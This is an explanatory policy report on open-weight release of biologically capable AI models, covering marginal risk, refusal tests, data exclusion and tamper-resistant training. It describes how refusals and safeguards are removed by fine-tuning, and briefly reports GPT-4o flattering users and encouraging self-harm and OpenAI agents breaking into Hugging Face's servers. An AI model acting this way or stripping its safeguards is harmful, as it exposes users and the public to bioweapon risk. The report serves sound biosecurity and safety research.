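# How AI Rules in the EU, the US, the UK and China Treat Open-Weight Release of Biologically Capable Models

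## What is an open-weight model, and what changes when it knows biology?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and share it without going through the company that built it. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France all publish models this way. Some of these models, along with a separate family trained on DNA and protein sequences, may be able to help someone make a biological weapon, which is why governments have begun to consider limits on what developers may publish.

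### Weights, training and training compute

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's input. A language model converts the input into numbers, multiplies and adds them with billions of weights, and predicts the next word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, the developer feeds in vast amounts of text, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. After trillions of words, the weights encode grammar, facts, some capacity for reasoning and, if the text included it, a good deal of biology. Nobody can look through the file and find where a given fact is stored, so facts can't easily be deleted.

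Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that starts from the finished weights and uses a small, selected set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines harmful requests. A hospital might use it to adapt a published model to medical notes. The result is called a derivative model, and anyone who has the weights can make one at a small fraction of the original cost. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that access to the weights therefore matters more for governance than the wording of a licence, which a developer can rarely enforce.

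Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every word or word fragment in the training text, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion word fragments of text would need 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the 10^25 threshold above which the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Lawmakers like the measure because developers can estimate it before training begins. However, it only roughly indicates a model's capability and doesn't show what subject the model was trained on, so a small protein model may worry a biosecurity official more than a far larger model of computer code.

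Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who has the finished weights can copy them for almost nothing.

### From internal use to fully open source

Developers can keep a model to themselves, release everything, or choose something in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these options into six levels and Bengio and colleagues use seven, but five are enough for understanding the law.

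| Release mode | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted service | Answers, through an app or a programming interface (API); the weights stay with the provider | Anthropic's Claude |
| Managed access | Use of the model, or sometimes the files, after a check on identity and purpose | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in its first phase |
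| Open weights | The weights, to download and run | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open source | Weights, training data and code, free of restrictions on use | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

A model can move down this table over time. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied misuse between stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, API customers got access next, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the developer's own account.

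Managed access works best while the model stays on the provider's machines. Solaiman points out that once approved users receive the files, the developer cannot fully monitor whether they share them. Leaks can also undermine a staged release. In 2022, the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted model.

The phrase "open source" is used in different ways in this subject. Most models called open source are only open-weight, because the developer does not release the training data and code. Meta's Llama models also come with restrictive licence terms. The EU AI Act's definition requires a free licence to use, modify and distribute the model, along with public weights, architecture and usage information. It does not require public training data, so a model can be open source under the Act without meeting the criteria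 in the last row of the table.

### Which controls survive publication

The provider of a hosted model has five main ways to stop a user who wants help with a weapon. It can fine-tune the model to refuse, run separate programs called filters that scan inputs and outputs, and have staff and software monitor patterns of use over weeks or months. It can also close a customer's account and, if the model itself turns out to be dangerous, patch it or take it offline.

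Anthropic used several of these together in 2026, when it found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had been running a downloaded model on their own computers, Anthropic would not have seen the misuse and would have had no accounts to close.

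Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, because each of these depends on the model running where the developer can reach it. The developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these as trivial for a user with the model to disable. Refusals are part of the weights, so they remain after download, but anyone who has the file can fine-tune the model further, and researchers have not yet found a reliable way to make refusals last. Data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous material out of training so that the model never learns it, also carries over to the downloaded model. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out viruses that can infect human cells, and *The time window before biological AI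 spreads* notes that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses generally.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate why open-weight models are harder to withdraw than hosted ones. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI could not have rolled back that model if it had shown a comparable fault. Hugging Face could delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think such removals do deter casual misusers, but copies already on private disks or other sites would still work. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but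 it can't make anyone switch to it.

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. A developer that delays release loses some months of the benefits of openness, while a mistaken release has no remedy. This favours caution where the possible harm is very large, but matters much less for the great majority of models, whose worst plausible misuse is minor.

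Hosted models are not safe by default either, because users find ways around their refusals and thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Microsoft and NVIDIA say in joint guidance, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The largest open models also need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run, so Tse and colleagues attribute the danger at the frontier mainly to well-resourced actors. But they add that a capable group can remove a model's safeguards once and republish the result, which people without that skill can then download.

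### Language models and biological models

A system is biologically capable if it could give real help with designing, making or handling harmful agents. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separates such systems into two quite different types, a distinction most later writers use.

General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek R1, learn biology from text. They can explain a paper, plan an experiment and suggest why one failed. CRISPR-GPT, a system built on a language model, helps researchers plan gene-editing experiments and write the protocols. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that junior researchers who used it carried out successful edits.

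Biological models learn directly from DNA or protein sequences. Evo 2 trains by predicting the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next word, and it outputs a score or a string of DNA letters rather than an explanation. ESM3, a protein model, produced a new fluorescent protein of the kind that makes jellyfish glow. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that the protein's sequence is 58% similar to its closest known relative, a gap that its developers equate with more than 500 million years of evolution. Laboratories use such proteins as harmless markers.

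In 2023, Sandbrink expected language models to make existing knowledge accessible to more people and biological models to extend what already skilled groups could do, though he called much of this speculative. Three years later, Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that AI gave real help with digital tasks but much less with physical laboratory work. The boundary between the two kinds of model has also blurred. Language models can now operate biological design software, and Claude has designed new protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, which researchers then confirmed in experiments.

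A developer who releases a chatbot's weights gives up its filters and account checks. A biological model often had few such safeguards to lose, because a request for a protein with a certain shape does not reveal its purpose in the way a typed question may, and Chan and colleagues find that the safety training developed for language models transfers poorly. Open release is also the norm in this field. Chan and colleagues cite analysts who counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. Of those 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those the analysts classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it, which suggests that developers were not considering misuse when they chose how to release their tools.

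A developer can combine restricted access with a limited release of weights, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3. It offered an API to selected users and published the weights of a small version for non-commercial use, according to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*.

### What openness gives

Much AI safety research depends on access to weights. Scientists who study how a model arrives at its answers need to look inside it, and an API returns only the answers. The release of DeepSeek R1 gave independent safety researchers a model close to the frontier to work on. Access to weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims about its model, which matters because companies do most of their own testing.

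Lower cost is another major argument for open weights. A university laboratory that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt a published one, for instance to a language that commercial developers neglect. Open weights also protect privacy, which matters especially in medicine, because a hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. They make experiments easier to reproduce, since a scientist can use exactly the same model years later, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted one. Reproducing the model itself, however, requires the training data and code.

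Defenders sometimes need open models urgently. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because closed models misclassified its reverse-engineering as an attack and blocked it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar argument in a public letter that July. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied within days that he doubted openness would make safeguards easier to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and several signatories sell the computing power used to run open ones.

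Measured economic gains are harder to find. Özcan and colleagues infer gains from older work on open science and open-source software, and acknowledge that evidence on open-weight AI is limited. The benefits to research and privacy are more certain because they follow directly from having the model's weights.

### Marginal risk

Both sides of the argument use the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. A model that repeats a textbook adds almost no risk, even if its answers look alarming on their own. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. The assessor specifies the threat, establishes the risk and defences that exist without the open model, shows what the published weights add, judges how hard the added risk would be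 to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

How much an open release changes depends on the models it is compared with. If a new open model is no better at biology than a hosted one that millions already use, it adds no capability, but it lacks the hosted model's filters and account bans. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models before release. The comparison with other open models is more informative because it shows what people could already obtain without supervision.

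Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases, a problem the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likened to boiling a frog. If each of ten releases raised the chance of a successful attack by 5% relative to the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the chance would end up 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure also does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding a model. At present, the developer usually makes that judgement.

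Seger and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models would be too dangerous to open-source, "at least initially", and gave material help with biological weapons as an example. Developers could ignore this advice. A government that wants to keep a model's weights private has to act before they are uploaded, because no later order to the developer can bring the copies back. It could prohibit the release, or it could require tests, documents and notices and leave the decision to the company. Does any law allow a release to be prohibited because of biological risk, or do the laws only impose requirements of the second kind?

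## How much biological risk does publishing weights add?

Whether governments need the power to stop a release depends on how much a published model would add to what an attacker can already do. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers test how much biology a model knows and, in a few cases, how much it helps people with laboratory work. Their results suggest that the open models of mid-2025 added little. Open models have improved a lot since then, and public testing of their biological capabilities has not kept up.

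### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone set out to misuse it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about the risk because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss further until it refused almost nothing and performed as well on biology as they could manage, with access to a web browser. They kept this version private.

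OpenAI judged the result against its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed o3, one of its hosted models, below that level, so it used o3 for comparison. It also compared the result with three leading open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

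The four main tests covered practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, errors in laboratory protocols, long written answers about biological threats, and troubleshooting of procedures that PhD biologists had used themselves. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other three. It was generally stronger than the open models, though often by very little. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, scored slightly above DeepSeek on protocol errors and was indistinguishable from all three open models on the written answers. It had a clear lead only in troubleshooting. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

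The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the extra training. OpenAI also found that on most of the tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

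Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and a better-equipped group might have got more out of gpt-oss. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter, and some results have error ranges several points wide. OpenAI was also evaluating a model it wanted to release.

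Time has weakened the conclusion more than any of these flaws. Even in August 2025, o3 was no longer at the top of OpenAI's range, because 19 days earlier the company had released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models refuse biological requests, reports that OpenAI still gave GPT-5.5 that classification in 2026. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not the critical level that follows it. A new open model that only matched o3 would now be well behind the hosted models, but the open models of 2026 have surpassed o3.

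### How far open models trail closed ones

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the frontier, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the lag at several months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, reached a similar result for a single model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and that it matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

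CAISI also ran two science tests that include biology. FrontierScience draws on olympiad problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Weights | FrontierScience | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 90.9 ± 2.0 |
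| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The open models are close behind, and they match Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond. But that benchmark also covers physics and chemistry, and a model could answer every question without being much use to someone trying to make a weapon.

The only test of sensitive biology in CAISI's report measured how willing models were to answer questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail without checking accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as much as a correct one. The results give some evidence about the safeguards on GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, but very little about how much the model knows.

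Governments have published more about hacking than about biological risk. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI reported only on its cyber capabilities. UK AISI's first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models also concerned cyber capabilities, and found that the gap had narrowed during the year (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open models since January 2025 and highlighted their findings on security flaws and political bias.

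Two groups outside government have looked at biology more directly. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the US research organisation RAND, said in an interview that RAND published that her team had evaluated "a few" open-weight models, found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and removed their safeguards easily and cheaply. She doesn't name the models or the tests in the interview, so readers can't tell how large the remaining gap is. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

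Both results suggest that open models are also months behind in biology. If the lag is four to six months, they would have caught up with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High, between November 2025 and January 2026. This projection is rough because it relies on a general measure of ability, and a model can be strong in code but weaker in biology. Still, it is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's 2025 finding when judging a model published today.

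The lag may also make open models look safer than they are. Tse and colleagues argue that a hosted model can fairly be judged with its filters and monitoring switched on, but an open model should be judged by what a well-resourced group could turn it into. They conclude that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one.

### From answers to laboratory work

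Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Each stage takes skill and equipment, and failure at any stage can end the attempt.

The best evidence on the skill involved comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a preregistered randomised trial. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of hands-on laboratory tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Some participants could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. Independent assessors judged the results. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

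Of the participants with a language model, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one. The groups were roughly equal in size, so that is about four people versus five. Almost everyone in both groups failed, which supports the view that practical skill is a barrier. But so few people succeeded that the results can't rule out a substantial effect. Even if ten people had succeeded with a model and five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

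Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, though the interval around that estimate included no benefit. The study suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped novices somewhat with single tasks but did not make them competent at the whole procedure.

The trial's main limit is the age of its models. This matters less for open release, because if open models trail by four to six months, the tested models roughly match what anyone could download by early 2026. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models that developers are publishing now, or about trained biologists, who may be better able to act on a model's suggestions.

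High test scores don't establish how much risk a model adds either. Chan and colleagues point out that test questions may resemble a model's training data, that developers can tune a model to a test, and that success on written tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. In a RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish one model from another. The recent gains came mostly on difficult questions, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks. Rising scores are therefore probably some evidence of added risk, but nobody has yet established how well they predict success in a laboratory.

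Language models may also lower the skill needed to use other software. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how coding agents, language models that can write and run programs, help less experienced researchers work with biological models. A published language model may therefore add more risk when capable biological models are also free to download. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said she worries more about open biological tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' proprietary tools. She also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

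The effect of publication depends on who downloads the model. RAND (2026), announcing a biosecurity strategy by Guerra's team, says that a lone individual with few resources may fail if cut off from materials and information. A state programme has other sources of both, and is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of being caught. Published weights probably matter most for small groups between these extremes, which have some training and equipment but gaps in their expertise. The trial of novices did not include such people.

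### What a hosted provider can detect

The misuse of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved actual users, whereas the studies above rely on simulated attackers and volunteers. The wording that CBS News quotes, "could support", is cautious and does not mean that anyone came close to a weapon.

Nobody collects comparable records for models run on private computers, so the lack of similar disclosures about open models is weak evidence that no one has misused them. People whom Anthropic bans can also switch to a downloaded model that is perhaps only a few months less capable.

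RAND's strategy relies on detection because determined groups can get around restrictions. Signs that look harmless separately can form a warning when seen together. Two of the strategy's nine measures involve monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. Monitoring largely misses private use of an open model, which leaves companies with less to share. Publishing weights therefore makes the strategy depend more on the measures that still work, such as checks on customers who order biological materials, rapid response to outbreaks and investigation of who caused them.

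Releasing a model's weights can also put closed models at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring would make the same search harder.

### The case from marginal risk, and where it weakens

Under the marginal-risk argument, withholding a model such as gpt-oss would deprive users of the benefits of openness without hindering an attacker who can already download an equally capable model. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little once the weights were public. The argument was strong for gpt-oss in August 2025.

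The marginal-risk argument weakens when developers use it repeatedly, because each published model joins the baseline for the next and the small increases add up. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of such releases could raise open models to High or Critical, the framework's top level. Noisy tests make the increases harder to notice. If a test has an error range of several points, each developer in turn can truthfully report no clear gain over the last model.

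The choice of baseline also matters. In October 2026, Moonshot said of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). A developer could adopt the same rule for biology. If the "absolute frontier" includes hosted models, an open model that stays a few months behind them would always pass, however dangerous both became. The rule would also ignore the loss of monitoring that comes with publishing weights.

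OpenAI's comparison with o3 had a milder form of the same problem. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate what an attacker might extract by getting around its safeguards. This baseline is fair if hosted safeguards are easy to defeat. But as providers get better at detecting misuse, attackers will get less out of hosted models, and the same comparison will understate what an open release adds.

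Test scores also leave out some ways a release can increase risk. Wallace and colleagues mention how easily users can run or adapt a model and how often it makes things up. A model that scores no higher than its rivals but runs on cheaper hardware could still give more people the same capability.

For these reasons, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is regardless of what else is available. A fixed limit would stop the baseline from rising. But a developer who follows the limit alone gives up the benefits of release while a competitor publishes a similar model anyway. The limit protects people only if most developers of capable models follow it, which probably requires governments to act. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that British and American government bodies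 have described restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

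## Can safeguards survive once weights are public?

Instead of restricting publication, a government could require developers to build safeguards into the weights before release. This would help only if the safeguards could survive attempts to remove them. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, leave hazardous material out of its training data, or use training methods meant to resist tampering. Users can easily undo refusal training. Excluding hazardous data has lasted much longer than refusal training in small language models, but it has worked less well in biological models. Outside researchers have repeatedly defeated tamper-resistant training.

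### Refusal training

Developers usually add refusals near the end of training. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, until it also declines similar requests it has not seen. This changes how the model responds, but the biology it learned earlier stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that describes the effect of such fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain.

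SecureBio measured how often models refuse before anyone alters them. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions in its *BioTIER* test. Models should not answer 398 of them for the general public, because 249 concern narrow topics with catastrophic potential and 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but could cause serious harm. The other 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times, and retested four of the closed models on 2 July 2026. The scores below are the percentage of the 398 risky questions that a model refused.

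| Model | Weights | First test | July retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5 | 73.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6 | |

Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the risky questions. Openness is only part of the explanation, since Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9 to 12% of them. The refusal scores also include requests that a provider's filters blocked, so some of the closed models' lead comes from those filters.

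Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement came almost entirely from new blocking in Google's API. Hosted safeguards can also weaken, as retests of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 show.

Strict refusals can hinder legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. But Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on risky questions with almost no change on harmless ones, so a developer can make a model stricter on risky questions without losing much usefulness.

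The test does not cover attempts to trick a model, multi-turn conversations or languages other than English, and it does not check whether answers are correct. GLM-5.2 refused a third of SecureBio's questions but none of SaferAI's tasks, so the result depends heavily on what testers ask. Refusals may also be a poor guide to a model's biological output. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a language model's refusals did little to predict the risk of the protein sequences it produced.

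The larger problem for open weights is that refusals can be removed. RAND's team found this cheap and within reach of many capable actors, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of published language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Refusals still stop some casual users who use a model unmodified. But SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strictest closed models offer little practical security when a capable, permissive open model is freely available.

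### Data exclusion in language models

An attacker who removes a model's refusals cannot uncover hazardous biology that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested how well filtering the training text keeps a model from learning it. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered the text for some of them.

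The first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. A second program, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then checked whether the flagged documents were a concern. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second program and removed everything the list had flagged, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. This also removed many harmless documents. Even the two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

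The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Some of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense.

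To test durability, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on scientific text about the excluded subjects for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights), using about 300 million word fragments. The models still resisted learning the material, and they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods. The team also trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use, and their scores on hazardous topics did not rise. By contrast, circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working.

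These results are better than anything researchers have shown for refusals, but 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the lack of good training material to be the greater obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make even though their contents are fairly harmless. Nobody has tested how much a lack of training material would hold back a well-funded group.

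Data exclusion also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences held when the team combined supplied text with further training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the right documents gains little from a model, because they could read the documents themselves. This is less convincing for a novice, who may need help understanding them. It is also unclear how well a model without the background knowledge could find the right documents, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

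The models in the study were small, less capable than other open models of their size, and not trained to follow instructions, so results may differ for frontier models. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's worst-case study found little effect from the filtering in gpt-oss, and they suggest that success may depend on how a developer carries it out. Outsiders can't easily find out what went wrong, because the companies that mention filtering have not said exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The evidence so far suggests that the effects of filtering last longer when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a narrow topic. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can produce without specialist facts.

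### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

Data exclusion matters more for biological models because refusals hardly apply to them. EvolutionaryScale removed sequences relevant to biosafety from ESM3's training data. Evo 2's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans and other animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to publish a model of DNA without also publishing a tool for working on dangerous viruses, and at first Evo 2 performed badly on such viruses.

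This restriction also affects public health researchers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus might change and to speed up vaccine development. A model that performs poorly on human viruses is less useful for such work.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether the data exclusion in Evo 2 would last. Their framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. A small amount of further training on some viruses restored the model's ability to predict the sequences of closely related species that the team had held back. Its predictions about mutations also improved, from 0.03 to 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no relationship with laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement. That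 is close to the score of ESM 2, an older protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses. Even before further training, Evo 2's internal activity contained some of the relevant information. Wei and colleagues concluded that developers should not rely on data exclusion alone.

The results give several reasons to question how serious the danger is. Recovery was much weaker for more distant relatives, and in one of the two virus families tested it was negligible even after much longer training. Excluding a broad group of viruses may therefore still make recovery harder. Matching ESM 2 is also weak evidence of danger, since a score of 0.16 is too low to be of much practical use. Wei and colleagues say the abilities they recovered are limited and not readily exploitable.

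The evidence on disease severity is even thinner. It comes from a few hundred strains of one type of virus. Evo 2's best score was 0.46, but a general language model with no training on DNA sequences scored roughly 0.26, so simple patterns in the data may account for part of the result. Chan and colleagues warn that some sequence tests reward features as basic as length or chemical composition. Wei and colleagues reply that a known problem of this kind does not directly apply to their test because it concerned a different sort of prediction. They tested only the smaller version of one model.

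Other studies have found similar weaknesses. Chan and colleagues describe a team that fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data excluded from its training and restored a modest ability to analyse a human virus. Another group got ESM3 to reproduce known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts. This shows that the exclusion was incomplete, but because the proteins were already known, it is little evidence of whether the model could design a new threat.

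Data exclusion lasted less well in Evo 2 than in O'Brien's language models, probably in part because viral sequences are in public databases, where anyone who wants to restore the missing ability can get them. Some researchers have therefore proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict access to the most sensitive data.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning. A common approach simulates attempts to undo the safeguard during training and adjusts the weights until those attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR and reported that its safeguards held after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, later tests by other researchers found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent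 and less capable in unrelated subjects.

Casper and colleagues found in a March 2026 review that developers of new defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams tested the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and the longer-lasting ones usually damaged the model's general knowledge. The defences may fail because developers train them against a narrow set of changes, while an attacker can choose any change that works. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

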